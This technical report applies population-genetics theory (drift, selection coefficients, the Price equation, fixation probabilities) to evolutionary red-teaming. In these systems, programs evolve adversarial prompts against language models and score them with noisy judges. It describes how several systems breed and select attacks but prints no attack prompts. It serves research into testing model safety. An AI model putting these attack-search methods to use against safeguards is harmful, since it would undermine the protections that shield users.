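# Genetic drift and selection in evolutionary red-teaming with noisy judges

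## How evolutionary red-teaming works and where the judge enters

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it misbehave so that its developers learn about failures before anyone exploits them. Doing this by hand is slow. Evolutionary red-teaming automates it with a method from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that solves problems by imitating natural selection. A program keeps a population of adversarial prompts or attack strategies, varies them, tries them on the model under test (the target model), scores the results and creates new candidates from the high scorers. The scores come from a judge, which classifies the target's response as a successful or failed attack. The judge is usually a classifier or a language model with grading instructions, and sometimes only a list of phrases to match.

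Developers act on what these searches find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary method from 2024, helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. So it matters whether the prompts left at the end of a run are better attacks than the ones that died out. They may not be, because scores depend partly on luck, and a small population can change a great deal through luck alone. Biologists call that kind of change genetic drift, and they have a well-developed theory of when it overwhelms selection. Much of the theory can be applied to populations of prompts, with some care.

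### One turn of the loop

ToxSearch-S, the system described in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), has all the usual parts. It starts from 50 seed prompts sampled at random from four public collections of harmful questions. The target model, Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B, answers each one. OpenAI's moderation model then scores the answer between 0 and 1 for one category of harm. If the answer looks like a refusal (short, and matching one of 78 fixed patterns), the program multiplies the score by 0.85. The result is the prompt's fitness, the value that determines which prompts reproduce.

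Next the program groups similar prompts into "species" and, in its ordinary mode, picks two parents at random from one species. A second copy of the Llama model writes the offspring, either by rewriting one parent (mutation) or by merging two (crossover). The target answers the new prompts, the moderation model scores them, and they join the population. The cycle repeats until the run has scored 2,000 different prompts.

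Other systems implement the same steps differently. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) evolves code by having a coding agent edit the program that generates the attacks. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write entire multi-step attack systems. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a language model to swap one component of an attack for another. In all of these systems, a child keeps much of its parent's text or code. Selection depends on this because breeding from the best would achieve nothing if children did not resemble their parents.

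Mutations in nature have no aim, but a language model can be told to make the next attack stronger. AutoRISE's agent also forms a hypothesis about why the last version succeeded or failed before it edits anything. A population could therefore improve without selection, just because the new variants are good, so a rising average score is weak evidence that selection is working. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) tested this to some extent in *Rainbow Teaming*. They compared the full method with a version that generated each prompt from scratch, and found that building on earlier prompts gave a higher attack success rate (ASR), here the share of final prompts that a judge counts as successful.

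### Where the score acts

The judge is the only part of the loop that ties survival to harm. Everything downstream of it works from a number.

That number is a noisy measurement. Targets usually generate responses partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Each candidate has a true success probability *p*, the chance that it draws a response that really is harmful. For strong targets, *p* can be well below 1 even for candidates that have already succeeded. Gautam and colleagues replayed successful attacks and found per-prompt replay rates of about 29% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 43% on its o4-mini. The judge also makes mistakes, so the judged success probability *q*, the chance that the judge calls the candidate's response a success, can differ from *p*. Selection can act only on *q*, and in most systems it acts on one judged response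 per candidate.

Judges make these mistakes fairly often. Yuan and colleagues checked their judge, the yes/no classifier that comes with the public benchmark HarmBench, against the majority vote of human annotators on 200 responses. It agreed with the majority 88.5% of the time, but its specificity was 0.75, meaning it counted a quarter of the harmless responses as successes.

How long a scoring mistake lasts depends on whether the program ever scores the candidate again. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025), the predecessor of ToxSearch-S, evaluates each prompt only once. A weak prompt that happens to draw one bad answer keeps its lucky score for as long as it stays in the population, and it breeds because of that score. Yuan and colleagues remove one source of luck by setting the target's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero, so that a given prompt gets a reproducible answer.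 But they still compare their candidate systems on a small subset of the benchmark, and a different subset might well produce a different winner.

The score also affects decisions other than the choice of parents, and an error in it can affect any of them. In one version of ToxSearch-S, the highest-scoring prompt in each species becomes its representative, and distance from the representative determines which other prompts belong. When a species exceeds 25 members, the program removes its lowest-scoring prompts from the breeding pool. A species whose best score has not improved over seven generations of breeding stops supplying parents. The trend in the average score determines how the program picks parents in the next round.

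ToxSearch is particularly sensitive to a single lucky score, because a prompt counts as elite only if it scores at least 70% of the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 0.5, so the elite threshold is 0.35. If one lucky response then scores 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.56, and every prompt between 0.35 and 0.56 loses its elite status although nothing about it has changed. Shelar and Desell report that they removed non-elites during their runs, so such a prompt could be lost permanently.

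### Four ways of keeping a population

In the textbook design, a *generational* population, the program scores a whole generation, chooses parents from it, and replaces all of it with their offspring. Each candidate has one chance to become a parent, so it can benefit from a lucky score only once, although its offspring may also get lucky scores. Population genetics usually starts from this design because it has the simplest mathematics.

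A *steady-state* population changes bit by bit. Offspring compete with existing members for the available places, so a high scorer can keep breeding indefinitely. This is usually written (μ + λ), for μ existing members and λ newcomers. ToxSearch works this way, with a population that grows over time. Shelar and Desell let it grow because early fixed-size versions quickly converged on a single topic and failed to find toxic responses. They attribute this to near-duplicates from one topic crowding out the rest. That may be right, but a small population also converges without selection, so convergence alone doesn't establish the cause.

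AutoRISE shrinks the population to a *single surviving champion*. The agent edits the attack program, the edited version runs for five minutes, and the edit stays only if the overall score goes up. That score is a weighted sum:

*S* = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage)

The success rate is the share of attempts that at least two of three judge models count as harmful. The two coverage terms also count judged successes, so 80% of the weight depends on the judges. The other 20% rewards prompts for differing from one another and from recent ones, and in a close contest it can cause an edit to be kept even though it made the attacks no more harmful. In the published pseudocode, each cycle has to beat the score of the cycle before it. Read literally, this means that after an edit is rejected, the next edit only has to beat the rejected edit's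 low score, which is easier than beating the program that survived. The actual implementation may differ.

The fourth design is an *archive* that keeps the best candidate in each cell. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, and its use in red-teaming dates from Rainbow Teaming. Samvelyan and colleagues use a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. At every step the program picks a random parent from the grid and a destination cell, favouring cells whose prompts score poorly. A language model then rewrites the parent to fit the destination. A judge compares the target's responses to the new prompt and to the cell's current prompt, and the winner takes the cell. The program repeats the comparison with the order swapped and goes by majority vote. Samvelyan and colleagues say they compare pairs instead of assigning scores because language models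 agree with people more often when they compare, and because a fixed scale can't register improvement beyond its maximum.

In such an archive, a prompt's quality matters only when it competes for a cell. Parents are drawn uniformly at random from the grid, so an excellent prompt has no more expected offspring per step than a poor one. The archive is therefore something like a hundred small contests that exchange material. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) loosens the competition for cells as well. Any candidate that scores above 0.6 enters its cell and stays, however many are already there, and parents are again drawn at random from the archive. Prompts scoring 0.61 and 0.99 then have the same expected number of offspring, so there is no selection between them, however good the judge is.

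Mitra combines the archive with stronger parent selection. In each tournament, the program draws three candidates from the archive and breeds from the best. This helps only if the three differ in score, and against one target every strategy peaked at the same middling score.

The table below describes five systems from 2025 and 2026. The design of ToxSearch-S has changed between papers. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) used 100 seeds and 50 generations. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) also used 100 seeds but stopped at 1,000 evaluations. Both took their scores from Google's Perspective toxicity classifier. The ToxSearch-S row describes the November 2026 version, which uses OpenAI's moderation model as judge.

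| System | Population | Evaluations per run | Judge | Score scale | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxSearch-S, by Shelar and Desell | 50 seeds, then growing; one variant caps each species at 25 | 2,000 prompts | OpenAI moderation model | 0 to 1, cut by 15% for refusals | Parents drawn by species; stalled species stop breeding |
| AgenticRed, by Yuan and colleagues | Growing archive of attack systems; several new candidates per generation | Each candidate on a small subset of behaviours, the winner on a fuller set | HarmBench classifier, yes or no | ASR: share of tested behaviours judged successful | Best candidate of each generation joins the archive |
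| AutoRISE, by Gautam and colleagues | One program | 30, 36 or 150 cycles of five minutes | Majority of three language models | Weighted sum, 0 to 1 | Keep the edit if the sum rises |
| RainbowPlus, by Dang and colleagues | Archive with 100 seeds and any number of prompts per cell | 1,000 iterations of 20 mutations, minus near-duplicates | Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | Probability of "unsafe", 0 to 1 | Keep everything above 0.6; parents at random |
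| MAP-Elites study of June 2026, by Mitra | 30 per generation; archive of 216 cells, one candidate each | Up to 30 generations, so about 900 | List of refusal phrases | 0, 0.4 or 1; an appendix adds 0.8 | Best of three breeds; a strictly higher score takes the cell |

The evaluation counts seem large, but most evaluations score new candidates and very few are used to measure old ones better. ToxSearch-S, for example, uses its 2,000 evaluations to score 2,000 different prompts once each.

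### Genetic drift

Suppose a population has ten equally good prompts, five of type A and five of type B. A coin toss fills each of the ten places in the next generation, with heads for A and tails for B. Ten tosses give an even split only about one time in four. If A gets seven places, a parent chosen at random is now an A 70% of the time, so the next round needs a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Nothing pulls the split back towards even. It changes at random until one type holds all ten places, and then it stays fixed because no parent of the other type remains. *Structural Drift*, a 2010 paper on sequential learning, also describes this process as a random walk that repeated tosses of a biased coin drive to all heads or all tails.

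Each of the ten offspring has one parent, drawn at random from the ten prompts, and several may share the same parent. The chance that a given prompt has no offspring is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so three or four of the ten lines typically end in the first round. With no mutation and independent draws, the whole population descends from one founder after an average of between 17 and 18 generations, and each founder is equally likely to be that one. *Quantitative Immunology for Physicists* (2019) gives the general rule that in a population of *N* equal members, a single member's line takes over with probability 1/*N*, and a group of *n* supplies the eventual ancestor with probability *n*/*N*.

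In red-teaming, the rule for groups is the one that can mislead an analyst. Suppose four of the ten seed prompts share a phrase that has no effect on the target. The final population has a 40% chance of consisting entirely of prompts with that phrase. If it does, an analyst would see that every survivor has the phrase and descends from a seed that had it, and could easily conclude that the phrase is what defeats the target.

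In a real run, the judge's scores influence which candidates reproduce. Selection outweighs drift when the better candidates' reproductive advantage is large enough for the size of the population, and that advantage depends on the judge's scores. If the judge's verdicts are close to random, or if every candidate gets the same score, the run moves back towards pure drift. The role of chance varies with the design. For example, if an archive replaces a prompt only when a new one scores strictly higher, a tie leaves the existing prompt in place, so chance affects the outcome through which prompt was found first.

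Theorists of evolutionary algorithms use "genetic drift" in the biologists' sense. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) studies algorithms that keep a list of probabilities, one for each bit of a solution, instead of a population. In these algorithms, genetic drift occurs when fitness gives no clear signal and small random steps add up to move the probabilities. The usual test case is a neutral bit, whose probability moves towards 0 or 1 even though the bit has no effect on fitness.

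The same field also uses *drift analysis*, where drift means the expected progress towards a goal in one step. This is nearly the opposite of genetic drift, which has no systematic direction. If an algorithm's distance from the goal shrinks by at least δ per step on average, the expected number of steps to reach it from a distance *d* is at most *d*/δ.

People who build automated attacks use "drift" in a third sense, to mean that an attacker model strays from its task, for instance by settling on a harmless related topic partway through a long exchange. This can happen within a single attack, without a population or inheritance. From here on, drift means genetic drift.

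## When selection outweighs drift

In the coin-toss example, all ten prompts were equally good. In a real run, some are better than others, and the outcome depends on how large a reproductive advantage the judge's scores give the better prompts.

Biologists measure the advantage in two ways. The *selection gradient* is the slope of a candidate's expected number of offspring against its true success probability *p*. If prompts with *p* = 0.4 have 1.1 offspring on average and prompts with *p* = 0.3 have 0.9, the gradient is 0.2/0.1 = 2. A gradient of zero means better attacks have no more offspring on average than worse ones.

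The *selection coefficient*, *s*, compares two variants, where a variant is anything offspring can inherit, such as a phrase. It is the difference between the variants' expected numbers of offspring, divided by the population average. In a population of constant size, the average is one, so *s* is the gradient multiplied by the difference in *p*. In the example, *s* is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is very strong selection by biological standards.

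### Selection and rewriting in the Price equation

A run's average can rise through selection or through better rewriting. The population geneticist George Price found an exact way to separate the two around 1970. In words, the change in a population's average trait equals the covariance between offspring number and the trait, plus the average change from parent to offspring, with each parent counted once per offspring. In symbols:

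Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is a parent's number of offspring, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. For red-teaming, *z* can be the true success probability *p*. The covariance is the selection term. The other term covers all other change in the trait, which in a red-teaming run comes mostly from rewriting.

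Suppose a population has four prompts, which produce four offspring:

| Parent's *p* | Number of offspring | Average *p* of its offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | none |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.35 |

The average *p* rises from 0.25 to 0.2875. If the offspring had been exact copies of their parents, it would have risen to 0.325, so the selection term is +0.075. Rewriting then lowered the average by 0.0375. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, proves the general case the same way, using symbols. He first changes each parent's share of the population while holding its trait fixed, then changes the trait while holding the new shares fixed. The two changes add up to the total change whatever the population consists of.

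Frank also writes the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. In the example, the slope is 6 offspring per unit of *p* and the variance of *p* is 0.0125, which again gives 0.075. The slope is the selection gradient realized in that generation. If every candidate has the same *p*, the variance is zero and selection has no effect, even with a perfect judge.

"As it turned out" is an important qualification. The prompt with *p* = 0.4 may have had two offspring because it was better or because it was lucky, and the equation puts both into the selection term. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, points out that Price's version is exact only in hindsight, once everyone has reproduced. Rice's own version uses expected offspring numbers, and he reserves the word "selection" for differences in expected reproduction that the trait itself causes. (It also has extra terms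 for populations whose total number of offspring is random. A program that creates a fixed number of candidates per generation can ignore most of these.)

The part due to luck can be large. If a program draws 30 parents at random, with replacement, from 30 candidates whose *p* has a standard deviation of 0.1, the parents' average *p* has a standard deviation of 0.1/√30, or about 0.018 (calculated here). So a program with a useless judge quite often records a gain or loss of two percentage points or more in one generation, all of which appears in the selection term.

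The rewriting term needs more attention here than it usually gets in biology, because a language model that reads feedback may improve most of the prompts it rewrites. In *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), one agent writes solutions and a judge agent returns a score and suggested changes. Passing on only the score lowered the result on a benchmark of plotting tasks from 59.85 to 54.30. Selection could still use the score, so the loss presumably came from worse rewriting.

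The rewriting term can also be negative, and its sign is hard to predict. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, ran 1,750 searches for better prompts and programs on nine ordinary tasks. In one experiment, they added a sentence telling the rewriting model to copy facts from the feedback into the new prompt. Accuracy at classifying bank customers' questions rose from 0.372 to 0.856. On a task about translation errors, the same sentence lowered accuracy by 0.061, probably because the original prompt already contained the facts the model needed.

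Yang and Shi also found that editing the best candidate so far was 0.238 more accurate, on average across seven tasks, than going back to the original prompt every time. This gain cannot all be credited to selection, because a better parent also makes different errors and so gives the rewriter different feedback. But good rewriting did need inheritance, since the helpful sentence got accuracy on the banking task only to 0.317 when every attempt started again from the original. The two terms of the Price equation add up within a generation, but over several generations an improvement from rewriting lasts only if the improved prompt has descendants.

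Selection on scores can help when the scores are accurate. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) uses a language model to evolve programs, and one of its test problems is packing circles into a space, where a computer can calculate the score exactly. On this problem, favoring high-scoring programs as parents beat both hill climbing and a random search that always started from the initial program. Scores from a noisy red-teaming judge provide much less reliable information for selection.

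### The selection coefficient in a two-way tournament

The simplest tournament draws two candidates at random and breeds from the one with the higher score. Suppose a population has two variants, with the better one making up a share *x*. When a tournament draws one of each, the better variant wins with probability ½ + *d*, where *d* is 0 if the judge does no better than chance and ½ if it always scores the better variant higher.

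Both entrants are the better variant with probability *x*², and then the parent is too. The tournament is mixed with probability 2*x*(1−*x*), and the better variant wins a share ½ + *d* of those. Its expected share among the parents is therefore

*x*² + 2*x*(1−*x*)(½ + *d*) = *x* + 2*d*·*x*(1−*x*)

The better variant's share, *x*, grows by 2*d*·*x*(1−*x*) per generation. The standard result for weak selection is *s*·*x*(1−*x*), so *s* = 2*d*. Offspring numbers give the same answer. A copy of the better variant has 1 + 2*d*(1−*x*) offspring on average and a copy of the worse one has 1 − 2*d*·*x*, a difference of 2*d* at every value of *x*.

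So *s* is 0.08 if the better variant wins 54% of mixed tournaments, and 0.014 if it wins 50.7%. The next section explains how the judge's error rates and the difference in *p* between the variants determine *d*.

The factor *x*(1−*x*) makes selection slow while a variant is rare. A new variant in a population of 30 has *x* = 1/30, and with *s* = 0.08 its expected share grows by about 0.0026 in the first generation, or less than a tenth of one prompt. It also has roughly a one-in-three chance of leaving no offspring in that generation.

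### The chance that a better variant takes over

A variant *fixes* when its share reaches 100%. Geneticists usually calculate the chance of fixation with the Wright–Fisher model, which applies the coin-toss example to a population of *N* and makes better variants more likely to be drawn as parents. Kimura's *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962) gives a general formula that needs only the mean and variance of the change in *x* over one generation. Kimura notes that the formula holds for asexual organisms and for haploids, which carry one copy of each gene. Prompts are most like these organisms.

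For a haploid population the mean change is *s*·*x*(1−*x*) and the variance is *x*(1−*x*)/*N*. The factor *x*(1−*x*) cancels when one divides the mean by the variance, which leaves *Ns*. Kimura's formula then gives the chance that a variant with share *x* eventually fixes:

*u*(*x*) = (1 − e^(−2*Nsx*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

A single new copy has *x* = 1/*N*, so its chance is (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*)). When *s* shrinks to zero this becomes 1/*N*, the neutral value. (Textbooks often print 4*Ns* where this has 2*Ns*, because most animals carry two copies of each gene.)

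The table applies the formula to a population of 30, the number of candidates per generation in Mitra's MAP-Elites study. It assumes a plain Wright–Fisher population, but Mitra's program draws its parents from a larger archive.

| *s* | *Ns* | One new copy of a better variant fixes | One new copy of an equally worse variant fixes | Better variant wins from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.50 |
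| 0.014 | 0.42 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.60 |
| 0.08 | 2.4 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.92 |

Even with *s* = 0.08, a better prompt that appears once dies out about 85% of the time. Selection this strong does keep bad variants out, since a good one is about a hundred times as likely to fix as an equally bad one. With *s* = 0.014, the ratio is only 2.25, so a run will fix many changes that make its attacks worse. Even if half the population starts with the better variant, the worse one takes over 40% of the time.

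In both the formula and the table, the outcome depends mainly on the product of *s* and the population size. Drift takes on the order of *N* generations to settle the outcome by chance, where *N* is the population size, while selection takes on the order of 1/*s* generations to change the shares much. If 1/*s* is larger than *N*, chance usually settles the outcome first. In real populations the relevant size is the *effective* population size, *N*e, which is often smaller than *N*. Drift therefore dominates when *N*e·*s* is below about 1.

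Sewall Wright and Motoo Kimura worked out most of the mathematics behind this rule, and Tomoko Ohta built her nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution on it in 1973. Ohta argued that slightly harmful mutations behave almost like neutral ones in small populations, while selection removes them from large ones. The threshold is gradual. If two variants start at equal frequency, the better one eventually replaces the other in 52% of cases when *N*e·*s* is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

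When selection is weak, the total expected advance is a fixed multiple of the advance in the first generation, and for haploids that multiple is *N*e. Kimura credits this observation to Alan Robertson, who studied the limits of selective breeding. In the table's second row, selection shifts an even split by 0.014 × 0.25 = 0.0035 in the first generation. Multiplying by *N*e = 30 gives 0.105, close to the full formula's 0.10. In a small population, selection makes only a few generations' worth of progress before drift uses up the variation.

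A rewriting model keeps supplying new variants, so no variant in a red-teaming run has to stay fixed permanently. The outcome still depends on the product *Ns*. *Cancer Evolution*, a review of mathematical models of tumours, gives the long-run distribution of *x*, the better variant's share of the population, when mutation goes both ways at equal rates. The better variant's advantage enters this distribution as a factor of e^(2*Nsx*). In a population of 30, the better variant is therefore about 2.3 times as likely to have nearly taken over as to have nearly disappeared if *s* is 0.014, and about 120 times as likely if *s* is 0.08 (calculated here).

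### Effective population size

The effective population size is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the actual one. A good approximation for a constant population is

*N*e ≈ *N* / (variance in offspring number)

In a Wright–Fisher population without selection, the variance is about 1, so *N*e is about *N*. Anything that concentrates reproduction in fewer candidates raises the variance and lowers *N*e.

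A noisy judge lowers the effective population size, *N*e, below the actual size, *N*. Suppose its scores are pure noise but never tie, and each candidate keeps one score for the whole generation. Let *r* be a candidate's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A candidate enters two two-way tournaments on average and wins each with probability *r*, so it expects 2*r* offspring. Since the ranks are random, 2*r* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and its variance is ⅓. Chance in how many tournaments a candidate enters and wins adds another 1. The total variance in offspring number is therefore 4/3, which makes *N*e about 0.75*N*.

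In tournaments of three, a candidate has 3*r*² offspring on average. The total variance is 9/5, so *N*e is about 0.56*N*. If the program keeps only the top *K* scorers and draws all parents from them, the variance is *N*/*K*, so *N*e is about *K*. These results are derived here and assume a large population and luck that is independent in each generation. In a neutral population, all candidates descend from one founder after about 2*N*e generations, and the last column below lists this time.

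| How the program picks parents from 30 candidates with random scores | Variance in offspring number | *N*e | Generations until one founder's line takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| Tournaments of two | 1.33 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Tournaments of three | 1.8 | 16.7 | 33 |
| Top five only | 6 | 5 | 10 |

All four programs have the same worthless judge. The ones that select harder just drift faster.

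Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, ran simulations that can test this. They gave every candidate the same fitness, switched off mutation and crossover, and counted the generations until the whole population was identical, averaging over 100 runs. With parents drawn at random, a population of 100 took 205 generations and one of 400 took 818, compared with the 200 and 800 that the rule predicts.

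Their experiments with ranking more closely resemble selection by a noisy judge. The program ranked the identical candidates at random in each generation, and higher-ranked candidates had more offspring. Linear ranking at its strongest setting gives the same expected offspring numbers as two-way tournaments. Under exponential ranking, each candidate's chance of becoming a parent is a fixed fraction *c* of the next-higher candidate's chance, so a smaller *c* means stronger selection. The predictions for 300 candidates were calculated for this report by dividing 2*N* by the variance in offspring number.

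| Ranking rule, 300 candidates | Predicted generations | Measured generations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, strongest setting | 450 | 448 |
| Exponential, *c* = 0.995 | 508 | 507 |
| Exponential, *c* = 0.9801 | 198 | 180 |
| Exponential, *c* = 0.9046 | 40 | 41 |
| Exponential, *c* = 0.8179 | 20 | 20 |

The agreement is very good for such a simple rule. The largest gap, 198 against 180, is within the range expected from 100 runs. Gulayeva and colleagues found that population size hardly mattered under the strongest selection. At *c* = 0.8179, populations of 40 lasted 18 generations and populations of 300 lasted 20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding candidates does little to slow drift if the same few top ranks still produce nearly all the offspring.

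The way a program assigns offspring also affects drift. Gulayeva and colleagues tried a sampling method that gives each candidate its expected number of offspring, rounded up or down. Under the strongest linear ranking, this increased the time to uniformity from 448 generations to 1,195. Each rank had the same expected advantage in both cases, so a program can reduce drift this way without weakening selection.

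If all the candidates tie and the program breaks ties with a fresh coin toss in every contest, no candidate benefits from a lucky rank, and *N*e returns to *N*. In the simulations, tournament size then made no difference, provided that entrants went back into the pool after each contest. So a judge that gives finely graded random scores causes faster drift than one that gives every candidate the same score. A yes/no judge falls in between. If it calls a random share *q* of candidates successful, two-way tournaments have an offspring variance of 1 + *q*(1−*q*), which is never more than 1.25, so *N*e stays at 0.8*N* or above (worked here).

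ToxSearch and other programs that store scores are likely to do worse than these figures suggest, because lifetime offspring counts vary more than counts within a single generation.

Rattray and Shapiro, in *Noisy Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Algorithms and the Dynamics of Learning*, reach a similar result by a different method. They study Boltzmann selection, in which a candidate's chance of becoming a parent rises exponentially with its score. With bell-shaped noise, the overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an infinite population, so noise has no effect. In a finite population, noise reduces the gain and speeds the loss of variation. For weak selection, they show that multiplying the population by e^((*βσ*)²) offsets both effects, where *β* is the strength of selection and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. At *βσ* = 0.5, this requires 28% more candidates. By this report's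 calculation, the multiplier also equals the variance in offspring number that the noise produces, so the correction restores *N*e to its value without noise.

Noise does more harm in tournaments, because it also makes the better candidate less likely to win, which reduces *s* itself. Miller and Goldberg model this loss in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*. They also note that larger tournaments select more strongly. This raises *s* but lowers *N*e, so a larger tournament may not make up for a noisy judge. If the noise is bell-shaped and much larger than the real differences, there are no ties, and the population is large, going from two entrants to three raises *N*e·*s* by about 11%. With five entrants it is about the same as with two, and with ten it is 31% lower. Breeding only from the top sixth, such as five candidates out of 30, gives about 40% less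 than two-way tournaments (all figures calculated here). Stronger selection makes a run improve faster at first but stop improving sooner, so it may still be right for a short run.

The smaller *N*e also lowers the fixation chances given earlier. With two-way tournaments and a judge that is mostly noise, a population of 30 has an *N*e of 22.5. A new variant's chance of fixing falls from 0.149 to about 0.116 if *s* is 0.08, and from 0.049 to about 0.044 if *s* is 0.014.

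So far each candidate's luck has been independent of the others', but some luck affects every copy of a variant at once. Suppose a program tests each generation on a few new harmful requests, and one phrase happens to suit this generation's requests. All the prompts with that phrase do well together, and having more of them doesn't average the luck away. Kimura studied selection that fluctuates like this. In one of his examples, the population is so large that ordinary drift is negligible, and a variant starts at 1% of the population. If the variant's average advantage is a tenth of the variance in that advantage, it takes over only about 3% of the time. Rice's equations also show that the effects of independent luck shrink as the population grows, while the effects of shared luck depend on how common the variant is.

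### When one prompt's descendants take over quickly

In a run with 30 candidates per generation, every candidate may descend from the same seed prompt after ten generations. One possible explanation is that this seed was the best attack and the program found it.

One seed's takeover of the population is not evidence that selection outweighed drift. If no new seeds are added, drift alone would eventually cause a takeover by some seed, and the analyst identifies which one only afterwards.

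The speed of a takeover is weak evidence of selection, because drift can also produce fast takeovers. If a program breeds from its top five scorers and its judge is pure noise, a takeover takes ten generations on average. Takeover times also vary widely. In one of Gulayeva and colleagues' experiments, with 100 identical candidates, the mean was 209 generations and the standard deviation was 113. In a large neutral population, about one takeover in eight happens in less than half the average time (calculated for this report).

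Selection can be slow. With *s* = 0.08, and ignoring chance, a variant takes about 84 generations to go from one copy in 30 to 29, which is longer than drift takes on its own. If the better variant wins every mixed two-way tournament, it takes only about seven (both figures were calculated for this report). A takeover in ten generations could therefore result from an excellent judge and a greatly superior prompt, or from a worthless judge and a strict cut-off. To tell which, an analyst must at least know how the program chose parents.

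If the seed's descendants took over much too fast for drift to explain, even after allowing for the selection rule, they probably had a heritable advantage in reproduction. That advantage may not have been in true success, because selection acts on the judged success probability *q*. A phrase that the judge consistently mistakes for harm will spread just as a real improvement would. In programs that reward novelty or coverage, a line may also spread partly because it is novel or adds coverage.

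A population can look as if one line has taken over when none has. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row, accepting every valid change. These were single chains, so there was neither selection nor drift. In 87% of the 150 chains in their main experiment, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures, while a conventional random mutation operator produced about 143. The effect depended heavily on the model and on the wording of the instruction, and the programs used a tiny artificial language, so the effect may be weaker for prompts in English. But if a rewriting model keeps returning to the same few forms, unrelated lines will come to resemble each other. Similar text is therefore poor evidence of common descent, and checking descent requires a record of every candidate's parents.

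Re-evaluation, which means scoring candidates again on responses that were not used to select them, gives more direct evidence. If the winning seed and its early descendants draw harmful responses more often than the prompts they displaced, selection for true success is a plausible explanation, though a single lineage could still have been both better and lucky. If they do no better, and the re-evaluation was large enough to detect a difference, then being better attacks is not why they took over. Testing whether offspring number rose with *p* across the whole run requires the full ancestry records and the Price equation.

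## Random judge errors and the selection gradient

In a two-way tournament, the better of two prompts has a reproductive advantage of *s* = 2*d*, where ½ + *d* is its chance of beating the worse one. The value of *d* depends on how much better the prompt is and how well the judge tells harmful responses from harmless ones. The simplest model of a judge assumes random errors that are equally common for every candidate.

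Let *a* be the judge's true-positive rate, the chance that it calls a harmful response a success. Let *b* be its false-positive rate, the chance that it calls a harmless response a success. A candidate draws a harmful response with probability *p* and a harmless one with probability 1 − *p*, so its judged success probability is

*q* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + *Jp*, where *J* = *a* − *b*

*J* is the judge's discrimination, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to harm. Statisticians call it Youden's *J* and use it to rate diagnostic tests. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) apply the same equation to judges that compare language models. The difference a judge measures between two models is *J* times the true difference.

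The false-positive rate adds the same amount to every candidate's *q*, so it cancels when the program compares two candidates. But it still raises the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. With *b* = 0.1, a population of useless prompts has an ASR of 10%. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, warn that these errors build up when an attack gets many tries. At *b* = 0.1, a useless prompt has a 65% chance of being judged successful at least once in ten attempts (calculated here).

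Accuracy is a poor guide to *J* when harmful responses are rare. Collot and colleagues describe two judges tested on 1,000 samples, of which 8.3% were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the rest, giving a *J* of 0.61. The other caught 57% and cleared 92%, giving a *J* of 0.49. The second judge was more accurate, at 90% against 85%, because most of the samples were harmless. But in this model, selection is about a quarter stronger with the first judge.

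### One yes-or-no verdict per candidate

Suppose each candidate gets one response and one yes-or-no verdict, and the program breaks ties at random. The better candidate wins outright if it gets a yes and the other gets a no, and it wins half of the ties. Its chance of winning is

*q*₁(1 − *q*₂) + ½[*q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)] = ½ + (*q*₁ − *q*₂)/2 = ½ + *J*(*p*₁ − *p*₂)/2

So *d* = *J*(*p*₁ − *p*₂)/2, and the selection coefficient is *s* = *J*(*p*₁ − *p*₂).

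For example, a fairly good judge with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 has *J* = 0.8. For two prompts with *p* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.3, the values of *q* are then 0.42 and 0.34. Just over half of the contests end in a tie. The better prompt wins outright 28% of the time and loses outright 20% of the time. Adding half the ties to its wins gives it a 54% chance of becoming the parent. Its selection coefficient is 0.08.

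A perfect judge would raise that 54% only to 55%, because most of the noise in this example comes from the target. A prompt that works 40% of the time and one that works 30% of the time usually get the same result when each is tried once, so even a perfect judge usually couldn't tell which is better.

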